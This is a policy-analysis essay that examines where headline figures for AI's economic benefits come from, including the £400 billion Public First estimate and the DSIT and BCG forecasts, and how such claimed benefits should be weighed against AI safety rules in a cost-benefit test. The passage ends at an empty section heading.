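| Minutes saved per day | January–March, old version | April–June, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Group that starts in January | 10 | 16 |
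| Group that starts in April | – | 14 |

Beginners saved 10 minutes with the old version and 14 with the new one, so the upgrade saved about 4 more minutes. In the second quarter, experienced users saved 2 minutes more than beginners with the same version because they had practice. A busy season would also affect the waiting group, so it would distort the result only if the tool were more useful at busy times. A single survey in June would have combined the effects of the upgrade, practice and the season.

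If everyone already has access, a department can randomly choose some staff for extra training or encouragement. Suppose this raises the share who use the tool from 50 to 70 percent and reduces the average time spent on a set of tasks by 3 minutes. If the training or encouragement saves time only by getting more people to use the tool, the tool saves those extra users an average of 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 minutes.

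Under the guidance, evaluators should also record exactly what the comparison group uses. This has become more important since the trials because in April 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot, which can search and draft but has no access to the department's data. Evaluators should now credit the paid licence only with what it adds to the free version, which may be much less than 26 minutes.

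The Department for Business and Trade came close to running a proper experiment when it gave about 30 percent of its 1,000 licences to randomly chosen staff. If it had timed the same work for these staff and for a randomly chosen group without licences, it would have had a fair comparison at little extra cost. If the daily time staff spend on routine tasks has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, 300 people in each group would be enough to detect an average saving of about 14 minutes a day.

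## Where do the headline figures for AI's benefits come from?

Most headline figures for AI's economic benefits are forecasts made by multiplying a few assumptions together, and plausible changes to those assumptions can alter the result tenfold. Others are investment figures, which may include money that no company has promised to spend. Neither kind measures what a public program has achieved.

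### The source of the £400 billion

The £45 billion above covers only the British public sector. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 put the potential gain from AI for the whole economy at £400 billion by 2030. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition MP, asked what evidence supported this estimate. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that it came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned from the consultancy Public First.

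Skills England, a government agency, had already named the source of the £400 billion figure in *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025). But the agency wrote that AI could add "up to £400 billion", whereas Public First had estimated "over £400 billion", so it turned a minimum into a maximum. Stan (2026) points out in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* that the original claim also applied only "under the right conditions".

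Public First's *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023) mostly covers the value of Google's existing products. It also includes Google's recommendations to the government, such as more public computing power and "pro-innovation regulation". Google has an interest in a large estimate, which is a good reason to check the method but does not make the estimate wrong.

Public First used a language model to estimate how likely AI was to at least halve the time needed for each of 17,000 work tasks in an American database. It then weighted the tasks by their importance within each occupation, combined the occupations using employment and wages, and converted the results to British jobs. Finally, it assumed that AI would take 10 to 20 years to have its full effect.

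The methodology lists these steps but omits the numbers needed to repeat the calculation, including the share of tasks AI could speed up and how much of the full effect would arrive by 2030. The estimate is also closer to a gross benefit than a net one because, according to HRreview's *AI to boost UK economy by £400bn says Google report*, it leaves out the impact on some jobs and businesses.

### Do the old and new figures measure the same thing?

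In the same reply, the minister gave a newer government estimate that AI could add between £55 billion and £140 billion to gross value added (GVA), a measure of output close to GDP, in 2030. The central estimate was £120 billion. The minister called these estimates "hugely uncertain" and did not withdraw the £400 billion figure.

The new figure is the gain in a single year. Public First's £400 billion "by 2030" could also be a single year's gain, or it could be the total over all the years until then. If it is the total, and the gain grew by the same amount each year for seven years, the gain in the last year would be £100 billion. That is well within the government's range, so the two estimates would roughly agree.

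Public First's comparison with economic growth suggests that it meant a single year. It describes the gain as equivalent to annual growth of 2.6 percent. British GVA was £2,568 billion in 2024, and six years of such growth would add

£2,568 billion × (1.026⁶ − 1) ≈ £428 billion

to yearly output. The government's central estimate is therefore probably less than a third of the figure it replaces. The two still differ in scope, since Public First estimated the "value" of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, and the government estimated the effect of AI adoption on GVA.

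Another £400 billion figure measures something different. The consultancy BCG estimates that broad use of off-the-shelf AI tools could add around £400 billion to British GDP "over a decade" by raising productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. After ten years, yearly output would be only about 3 percent higher, or roughly £85 billion based on the government's forecast for the size of the economy in 2030. The £400 billion must therefore be the sum of the gains from all ten years.

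These figures compare an economy that adopts AI with one that doesn't. Firms are adopting AI with or without public support, so none of the figures measures the effect of a government program.

The government estimates that its program to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030 could add over £7.5 billion a year to output. *AI Skills Boost* (DSIT, 2026) calculates this by assuming that training raises each worker's output, which averages about £77,000 a year, by 1 percent.

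The 1 percent is an assumption, which DSIT describes as cautious. By January 2026, the companies involved had reported 1,001,147 completed courses. Even if a different person took each course and then produced 1 percent more, the gain would be about £770 million a year. The count includes the companies' training of their own employees, much of which might have happened without the program.

### How a forecast gets from tasks to GDP

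BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology* sets out the usual recipe:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can help with × increase in adoption × saving per task

Suppose AI can help with 40 percent of the work in an industry, the share of firms using it rises by 50 percentage points, and it makes those tasks 20 percent more productive. The industry's productivity then rises by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4 percent. The forecaster repeats this for each industry and combines the results, weighting each by the industry's size.

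Converting a gain in *total factor productivity*, meaning output from the same labour and capital, into a gain in GDP requires more assumptions. GDP may rise by more than productivity if firms respond by buying more equipment. But some of the gain never reaches GDP if workers who save time stay idle, or lose their jobs and do not find others.

DSIT starts from an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.39, 0.97 or 1.27 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over a decade, depending mainly on how fast firms adopt it. In the medium scenario, adoption rises from 5 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2034. DSIT then works out how much of the ten-year gain would arrive by 2030:

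ten-year gain = 1.0097¹⁰ − 1 = 10.1%

adoption in 2030 = 5% × (47 ÷ 5)^0.6 = 19.2%

share of the gain by 2030 = 19.2 ÷ 47 = 40.8%

gain in 2030 = 10.1% × 40.8% × £2,840 billion ≈ £117 billion

This is much more transparent than the Public First estimate, and anyone can test how much each assumption matters. DSIT assumes that adoption starts slowly and accelerates. If adoption rose by the same number of percentage points each year instead, it would reach 30 percent in 2030, and the gain would be about £185 billion.

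The formula also seems to contain a small error. Adoption in 2024 is already 11 percent of its final level (5 ÷ 47), so the formula counts 11 percent of the gain in that year, although the whole gain is supposed to come in the ten years after it. Counting only new adoption reduces the 2030 estimate to about £97 billion.

Adoption is hard to measure even today. Public First's *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity* reports that 34 percent of British workers use generative AI at work and that 44 percent of those, or 15 percent of all workers, use it daily. DSIT's starting point was 5 percent. In Australia, two-thirds of businesses report using AI in some form, but fewer than 10 percent call their use significant. A forecaster who combines a broad measure of adoption with savings measured among heavy users will overestimate the benefits.

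Google has since used slow adoption to argue for more training. According to Morningstar's *UK Risks Missing £200 Billion AI Boost, Google Warns*, the company said Britain would get only half of the £400 billion unless more people used AI.

### Why some forecasts are ten times higher than others

The best-known low forecast is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. About 20 percent of tasks were exposed to AI, and Acemoglu assumed that automating 23 percent of those would be profitable within the decade. That left 4.6 percent of all tasks. On these, AI would save 27 percent of labour costs, or about 14.4 percent of total costs:

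0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%

Allowing for extra investment, this comes to a rise in GDP of roughly 1 percent. The other forecasts are much higher:

| Forecast | Gain in GDP or labour productivity |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 1% after ten years |
| BCG, off-the-shelf tools | About 3% after ten years |
| BCG, with deeper use | About 8% after ten years |
| DSIT | 4% to 13.5% after ten years |
| Public First, read as a yearly gain | About 14% by 2030 |

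Assumptions that are not extreme individually can produce this gap when multiplied together. If AI can help with 40 percent of tasks instead of Acemoglu's 20, firms find it worthwhile for 60 percent of those instead of his 23, and it saves 30 percent of costs instead of his 14.4, the productivity gain is 7.2 percent. Each assumption is two to three times Acemoglu's, and the resulting gain is about eleven times as high.

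The evidence on savings probably isn't the main source of disagreement, since Acemoglu's 27 percent is an average from two early experiments that Public First also cites, one on professional writing and one on customer support. The share of tasks that firms will find it profitable to automate is more doubtful. Acemoglu took his figure of 23 percent from a study of computer vision, in which a firm often has to pay for a system built for its own needs. A language model can do many kinds of work with little adaptation, so the share should be higher.

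Acemoglu also based his estimate on the tools of the early 2020s, and DSIT assumed no significant improvement in what AI can do. AI has already improved a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites evidence that new models can complete longer and longer software tasks and that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. It includes OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research. Such systems can help with more tasks and sometimes do the whole job, and falling costs make more uses profitable. Acemoglu's figure now looks too low as a forecast for the coming decade.

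Even so, the highest forecasts may still be wrong, because firms have to reorganise their work to benefit. Carollo and colleagues expect large and lasting effects on productivity eventually, but find that the effects on the American economy so far appear small. Most firms use AI little or not at all, and the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. By contrast, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that the gains started to appear in 2025. National statistics alone cannot settle this, because they don't show how the American economy would have performed without AI.

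In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter use technology firms' investment to estimate how much AI could raise productivity. They note that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow to match. They calculate that this spending makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. That figure reflects what the firms seem to consider possible, but firms also invested heavily in railways and fibre-optic cable that later lost money. A boom in the AI sector would also raise productivity in the whole economy by much less.

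### Australia's more modest projection

The Australian Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026*, a projection of the next 40 years, describes AI as "a defining influence on the economy". But it projects average GDP growth of only 2 percent a year, down from 3 percent over the past 40 years, mainly because the population will grow more slowly and get older.

The Treasury assumes long-term productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year. *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?* (Grattan, 2026) quotes a separate Treasury analysis, which concludes that AI will supply "some, but not all" of that growth. In the Treasury's upside scenario, rapid progress in AI helps lift productivity growth to 1.5 to 2 percent. In the downside scenario, weak progress and other problems keep it at 0.5 to 0.8 percent. Over 40 years, the upside would raise output per hour by 81 to 121 percent and the downside by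 22 to 38 percent, compared with 61 percent in the main projection.

The 1.2 percent figure is the expected growth from all sources, but Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* presents it as the gain from AI alone.

In The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026), Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, argues that the government talks as if AI will transform the economy, but its projection would be unremarkable even without AI, since productivity growth was also 1.2 percent ten years ago. Browne also cites an estimate by the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, that AI will add A$26 billion to A$116 billion to yearly GDP in ten years' time. That is about 1 to 4 percent of a A$2.7 trillion economy, so the low end is close to Acemoglu's estimate.

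Browne is right that these numbers do not describe an economy in which machines replace most human experts. But growth ten years ago is the wrong baseline. Australian productivity has been mostly flat for a decade, and the Treasury puts its current underlying growth at 0.5 to 0.8 percent. If growth would otherwise stay there, returning to 1.2 percent would add 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points a year, partly because of AI.

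### What a £20 billion investment figure counts

Governments also promote AI with large investment figures. The British government has cited a figure of £20 billion for investment in its AI Growth Zone in North East England. A reply to a freedom-of-information request described this as an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's power. Such an estimate doesn't show whether companies have committed any of the money.

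An investment figure can be calculated by multiplying a site's power capacity by the cost of a data centre per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that an American AI campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt. At $1.30 to the pound, £20 billion would buy about 630 megawatts. Doubling the power available at a site would double the investment figure, even if no new investor joined. The figure would also rise if chips became more expensive, although the data centre would be no more useful.

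In March 2026 the Guardian published an investigation that challenged the government's AI investment announcements, and the government rejected it. Such disputes are hard to resolve when one total can combine signed contracts, intentions and estimates of what a site could hold. Spending to date and signed contracts are the firmest evidence of investment. Planning permission and a grid connection show that a project could go ahead, but not that anyone will pay for it.

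Even the money that companies spend may not add to total investment in Britain. A company might have built the same data centre elsewhere in the country without the zone, and giving a zone priority for grid connections may delay another project.

Outsiders have access to little official analysis. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* found that the government had not released national assessments of the zones' environmental and social impact. It also found that, between July 2024 and June 2026, 84 percent of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres were with businesses or their trade associations, which have an interest in optimistic figures.

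Comparing investment with GDP can also mislead. In remarks published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the country's treasurer described a A$150 billion pipeline of data centres by 2030 as about 5 percent of today's GDP. But this compares several years of investment with one year of GDP. If companies spent the money evenly over four years, it would equal about 1.4 percent of GDP a year, and much of it would pay for imported equipment.

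### Why building data centres raises GDP

GDP measures what a country produces, and statisticians usually calculate it from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

A data centre counts as investment while companies are building and equipping it, so it adds to GDP then even if it is never used. Imported chips add nothing to GDP, because statisticians add their value as investment and subtract it as imports.

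Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* to estimate the AI boom's effect on US GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that 75 percent of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP. The full model, which also allows for effects such as changes in interest rates, gives about the same answer. Including the consumer spending encouraged by the boom's rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6 percent.

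This simulation leaves out any effect of AI on productivity. Furman sees some signs of such an effect elsewhere but calls them "debatable and not large". The 0.3 percent is therefore not evidence that AI makes workers more productive, and any productivity gain would be additional.

Similar arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much £20 billion of data centres would add to British GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost. If 90 percent of the equipment and 10 percent of the rest were imported, as Furman assumes for American computers and construction, about £7 billion would be spent on British output over the years of building. The net gain would be smaller, because many of the builders and engineers would otherwise have worked on something else.

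The United States shows signs of this kind of displacement. The economy was already near full employment when the boom began, and higher interest rates discourage other investment, such as housing. Furman reports that private investment other than data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 percent after adjusting for costs. The AI boom may not have caused all of this, since factories and offices also face unrelated problems. Some AI spending also pays for higher prices instead of more equipment. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had raised the prices of memory chips and other goods enough to affect overall inflation.

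Official statements sometimes blur the difference between growth from building AI infrastructure and growth from higher productivity. Export Finance Australia's *World—Artificial intelligence provides upside for growth and productivity* discusses productivity improvements from AI and then cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add up to 0.3 percentage points to global growth in the near term. Australia's treasurer attributes what appears to be the same 0.3 points to *investment* in AI. If the treasurer is right, the figure mostly reflects spending on chips and buildings.

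The two effects also differ in how long they last. In Furman's simulation, if the data centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Firms that had learned to produce more with AI could keep doing so after construction slowed.

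## How should a claimed benefit count against a safety rule?

Only the part of AI's benefit that a safety rule would prevent or delay counts against the rule. This *forgone benefit* is usually much smaller than the total benefit forecast for AI. Exaggerated forecasts make the forgone benefit look larger than it is, and a government may then reject a rule that would have done more good than harm.

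### Which benefit a rule puts at risk

Suppose AI will add £100 billion to a country's output. A grant program is responsible for £1 billion of that, and a rule that makes companies test new AI models for dangerous abilities would prevent £2 billion of the £100 billion. The rule's cost is £2 billion, even if an opponent quotes the full £100 billion, because the other £98 billion would arrive with the rule in place. The £1 billion matters when the government decides whether to keep funding the program, but it has little bearing on the rule, which also covers AI that companies develop without grants. An evaluation showing that the program achieved nothing would therefore not reduce the rule's cost.

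The labels in American regulatory analysis can add to the confusion. Federal agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of large regulations, and *Could regulatory cost-benefit analysis stop frontier AI* points out that AI's benefits then count as "costs" of regulating and its risks as "benefits".

The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, argues that the best way to judge excessive state and local AI rules is by their opportunity cost, the value of what people give up because of them. That is the right idea, but analysts can easily count the same loss twice. If a company spends £1 million on compliance and so cancels a £1 million project, the compliance cost already includes most of the loss. An analyst should add only what the project would have been worth beyond its cost, including any gains to customers and other firms.

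### The test

A rule is worthwhile if

expected harm avoided > compliance cost + s × B

B is the true benefit of AI over the period in question, and s is the share of B lost because the rule prevents or delays it. The expected harm avoided is the size of the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability.

If s is 2 percent, the forgone benefit is £2 billion when B is £100 billion and £0.6 billion when B is £30 billion. A gap this large between estimates of B is realistic, since the British government's central estimate for 2030 is probably less than a third of the £400 billion estimate it replaced.

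Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost £400 billion, and the rule cuts that chance to 0.75 percent. The expected harm avoided is 0.0025 × £400 billion = £1 billion. If compliance costs £0.2 billion, the rule fails the test with the higher benefit (£1 billion against £2.2 billion) and passes with the lower one (£1 billion against £0.8 billion). If the rule avoided £5 billion of harm, it would pass either way, and nobody would need to settle the size of AI's benefit before adopting the rule.

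The share of the benefit that a rule forgoes, s, matters as much as the benefit itself, B, though it gets far less attention. A rule that forgoes 0.6 percent of £100 billion and one that forgoes 2 percent of £30 billion both cost £0.6 billion. For a delay, s depends on what happens afterwards. If the whole £100 billion arrives three months late, and each year of waiting reduces its value by 4 percent, the loss is about £1 billion. But if the product would have been useful for only two years before something better replaced it, and the replacement still arrives on schedule, the delay costs an eighth of the benefit, or £12.5 billion.

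Compliance cost is usually the easiest part to estimate. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* uses an official assessment that California commissioned for its rules on risk assessments and automated decisions. Official assessments like this one are also forecasts, so they deserve the same scrutiny as claims about benefits.

### How much to believe a claim

A government rarely knows B, but it can combine a new claim with earlier evidence and give more weight to whichever is more reliable. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by an American charity evaluator, sets out the standard method:

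best estimate = w × claim + (1 − w) × prior estimate

w = σₚ² ÷ (σₚ² + σ꜀²)

Here σₚ is the standard deviation of the prior estimate, which measures how far the truth might plausibly be from it, and σ꜀ is the typical size of the claim's error. Suppose earlier studies suggest that AI will add £30 billion, give or take £20 billion. A consultancy now claims £100 billion, but its method could easily be wrong by £40 billion. Then

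w = 20² ÷ (20² + 40²) = 0.2

best estimate = 0.2 × £100 billion + 0.8 × £30 billion = £44 billion

If the consultancy's method had a typical error of only £10 billion, w would be 0.8 and the best estimate would be £86 billion. Using the £44 billion estimate, the testing rule forgoes £0.88 billion of benefit. The rule then narrowly fails, because it avoids £1 billion of harm but costs £1.08 billion in total, so better evidence could easily change the decision.

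The hardest part is choosing the prior. GiveWell describes a beer-rating website that added ten imaginary reviews, each with the site's average score of 3.66, to every beer's real ones. A beer with two five-star reviews scored 3.88, and one with a hundred scored 4.88. The website had no formal reason for choosing ten, and GiveWell believes the site's rankings changed dramatically when it moved to a weaker prior. For AI, an analyst could start from other forecasts or from the effects of earlier technologies such as electricity. These priors would give different answers, so the analyst should show the result for each.

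The formula also assumes that errors in the claim and the prior are independent. Acemoglu's low forecast and Public First's high one draw on the same two early experiments, so if those experiments overstated the savings, both forecasts are too high. The formula doesn't correct for known bias either, so if a company's past forecasts have been twice the actual results, an analyst should halve its new forecast before averaging.

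Forecasters multiply assumptions, so an estimate may be as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. In that case, averaging the logarithms is better, and in this example it gives a middle estimate of about £38 billion. The expected value is somewhat higher because a few very large outcomes pull up the average.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Discounting a claimed benefit is even more important if someone picked the claim because it was the largest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less value than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Some estimates are too high by chance, and these are the most likely to rank highest.

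In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 options, the highest averages about 2, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. This overestimate shrinks when one option is much better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their figures for such cases, but the pattern remained.

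The same arithmetic applies when a minister chooses among forecasts of a single quantity. If AI's true benefit is £50 billion and each forecast has a typical error of £20 billion, the highest of three independent forecasts will average £67 billion, and the highest of 30 about £90 billion.

Choosing the highest estimate also favours options with weak evidence. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, used a simulation to compare 15 charity projects with good evidence and 15 speculative ones that were equally effective on average but whose estimates had errors four times as large. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93 percent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Always choosing the highest estimate among the projects with good evidence saved nearly twice as many lives. Weighting each estimate by its reliability did better still, because a speculative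 project could be chosen if its estimate was high enough.

The correction worked so well in that simulation because the true spread of results and errors was known, whereas governments have to guess both. But as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the highest-ranked option can still be the right choice. It is a mistake, though, to expect its full estimated value, as a government does when it counts the winning forecast, unadjusted, as a cost of a safety rule.

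### The same standard for harm

Estimates of harm need the same treatment. A campaigner who quotes the most alarming of 30 forecasts will exaggerate as much as a minister who quotes the most optimistic. As with benefits, the figure to use is the change the rule would make, not the total. If AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and a rule would reduce that to 0.99 percent, only the reduction of 0.01 percentage points counts in the rule's favour.

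The evidence for the harms a safety rule is meant to prevent is often worse than the evidence for benefits. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not use such forecasts at all.

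That argument is a good reason to distrust any single number, but not to treat the risk as zero. Suppose an official thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent. The expected risk is the average, just over 5 percent. The official would need evidence for the lower figure before using it.

If nobody can agree on a probability, a government can instead calculate how high it would have to be for the rule to pass:

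break-even probability = (compliance cost + s × B) ÷ (share of risk removed × size of harm)

If a rule costs £1.08 billion, as in the earlier example, and removes a tenth of the risk of a £1 trillion harm, it breaks even when the probability of that harm is about 1.1 percent. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 1.1 percent.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

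The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of human extinction society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. Society should keep using AI as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption ≤ growth rate from AI ÷ yearly risk

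For an average American, the left side is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, and the left side is the first divided by the second. It rises as people get richer, and society should stop when it reaches the right side, which is 10.

How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar, society should use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 percent risk of extinction.

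Jones made up the risk figures for illustration and deliberately chose a very high growth rate. Halving that rate to 5 percent would make the right side of the formula 5, and the answer would change from using AI for 40 years to not using it at all.

In a second version, society faces a single risk when it adopts AI, and the alternative is ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter of what it was. Jones reports the results for 10 percent growth and infinite consumption, and the other two results follow from the same formula.

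| What AI achieves | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Growth of 3% a year | 1.5% |
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% |
| Growth of 2% a year, death rate halved | 25.8% |
| Growth of 10% a year, death rate halved | 29.0% |

An extra percentage point of growth is close to the British government's medium scenario, but that scenario covers only a decade, while Jones assumes the gain lasts forever. Even infinite wealth justifies only a few more percentage points of risk, because extra money is worth little to people who already have plenty. Longer lives do not lose their value in the same way, so a claim that AI will cure major diseases can justify much more risk than a claim about GDP, and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Jones assumes, without offering evidence, that the death rate would halve.

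The model also leaves out the option of making AI safer before using it. *The AI Dilemma*, an extension of Jones's paper, adds a pause for safety research and the possibility of growth without AI. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much making it safer is worth. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per capita.

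In the main example, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years, even without counting future generations. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of them it was zero because the risk was too low or too hard to reduce. If the risk in the main example were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the best policy would be to spend nothing.

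This model does not rely on claims about AI's economic benefits, because safety spending reduces ordinary consumption, not AI's benefits. Its weak point is its assumption about how much risk each dollar removes. Jones had no data on this and chose a wide range of values, so the 8.1 percent depends on that range. Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism’s Limited Role* also argues that ordinary cost–benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

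A safety rule that slows AI down has a cost that Jones's spending does not, but the comparison still gives a sense of scale. A forgone benefit of £2 billion is less than 0.1 percent of Britain's yearly output, and it would be easy to justify if the rule reduced the risk as effectively as the spending in Jones's main example.

### Adopting a risky technology gradually

If people can learn about a danger by waiting, the choice is no longer just between using AI and banning it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back. When both technologies are equally suited to an industry, the industry should switch once

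N − O > μλη × [O ÷ (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N ÷ (ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where N is the industry's output with the new technology and O is its output with the old one. The right side is the expected loss from being unable to switch back. μ is the current probability that the new technology is harmful, λ is how quickly the harm would appear, and η is the chance of being stuck with the technology. The harm is δ times the new technology's output. gₙ and gₒ are the growth rates for the new and old technologies, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

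Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance of harm, which would take 20 years to appear on average. If no harm has appeared after 20 years, that chance falls to about 8 percent. The left side of the formula has also grown by then, so more industries should switch.

Under the formula, a larger claimed benefit can be a reason for more caution where the possible damage is large, but it is a reason to adopt sooner where the harm is smaller than the output. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, the safest industries should switch after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 43. If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent, the safest should switch after 9 years, but the most dangerous should wait for about 59. Faster growth increases the harm as well as the usefulness, because the model assumes that a more capable technology does more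 damage when it goes wrong.

These dates are illustrative, and many firms already use AI. In the model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. If some harms appear only when AI is used, trying it in a few industries first would be better than waiting. A government could allow it where mistakes do little harm and restrict it elsewhere until the evidence improves, an approach Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox.

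*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a similar policy for individual AI systems. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires a trial and uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. In a made-up example, a system has a 90 percent chance of producing £10 billion in benefits and a 10 percent chance of causing £60 billion in harm. Immediate release is worth £3 billion on average. If a trial costs £0.5 billion, including the cost of delay, and always detects a harmful system, testing first is worth £8.5 billion on average. If the trial detects only half of harmful systems, testing first is still worth £5.5 billion.

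### Objections to the test

If a medical AI system would save 1,000 lives a year, a safety rule that delays it by six months would lead to 500 deaths, a loss of $5 billion at the American value of $10 million per life. These deaths belong in the forgone benefit, and critics can fairly complain that they get less attention than deaths in an accident, because nobody can identify the people a delayed product would have saved. But the analyst needs evidence that this particular system would save lives and that the rule would delay it, and a forecast for AI as a whole doesn't provide either. If the evidence is good, the best response may be an exemption or a faster review for medical systems, which would leave the rule in place for other systems.

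Forecasts can also be too low. Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity now looks that way, and a fair discount must be able to raise a claim as well as lower it. With a claim of £10 billion, a prior of £50 billion and a weight of 0.2 on the claim, the best estimate is £42 billion. More powerful AI would probably also be more dangerous, however, so an analyst must assume the same AI on both sides of the test. The following figures, in billions of pounds, are made up:

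| | Forgone benefit | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Modest AI | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Very powerful AI | 6 | 10 |

If the two scenarios are equally likely, the rule forgoes an expected benefit of £3.3 billion and avoids an expected harm of £5.25 billion, so it passes if compliance costs less than £1.95 billion. An opponent who took the benefit from the scenario with very powerful AI and the harm from the one with modest AI would compare £6 billion with £0.5 billion and reject the rule.

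A safety rule might increase the benefit of AI. Tech Policy Press' *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* argues that testing would make people trust AI more and businesses adopt it faster. If a rule blocked 2 percent of the benefit but extra adoption added 3 percent, s would be −1 percent and the forgone benefit would be negative. The article cites surveys in which only 39 percent of Americans said they would trust AI at work and 96 percent said principles of trustworthy AI are important for trust. These answers make the idea plausible, but they don't show that a testing rule would change what businesses do. Until someone measures such an effect, a supporter of the rule should discount it as heavily as an opponent's unmeasured claim about lost growth.

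The most serious objection is that extinction may not belong in a sum of expected costs and benefits. In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people consider extinction much worse, because it also ends everything later generations would have done. Jones notes that this view could justify accepting less risk.

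Expected values could also justify almost any safety rule on the basis of a baseless claim about a tiny probability, if the possible harm is large enough. GiveWell responds by discounting extravagant claims more heavily when their possible error grows with their size. This works if errors follow a bell curve. But if a claim is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, a bigger claim still raises the estimate, so someone still has to judge whether there is any real evidence for the danger.

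A government could instead set a maximum acceptable risk of catastrophe and choose the rules that keep AI below it at the lowest economic cost. It would consider AI's benefits when choosing among those rules, but a higher growth forecast would not justify exceeding the limit. The government would still have to estimate the risk to know whether it was below the limit, and a limit set too low could lead to deaths by keeping useful systems off the market.

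## Have unverified benefit claims changed decisions about AI safety rules?

Governments have cited unverified benefit figures when delaying or opposing AI safety rules, but there is no clear case in which the figure caused the decision. In the best-documented cases, the government had chosen its direction before anyone calculated the figure.

If a figure drove a decision, it should have existed before the decision, and the details of the decision should fit it. For example, a government that repeals rules to save money should start with the rules that cost the most. Internal papers, or a change in the decision after someone corrected the figure, would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely have either.

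### The savings claimed for Europe's delay

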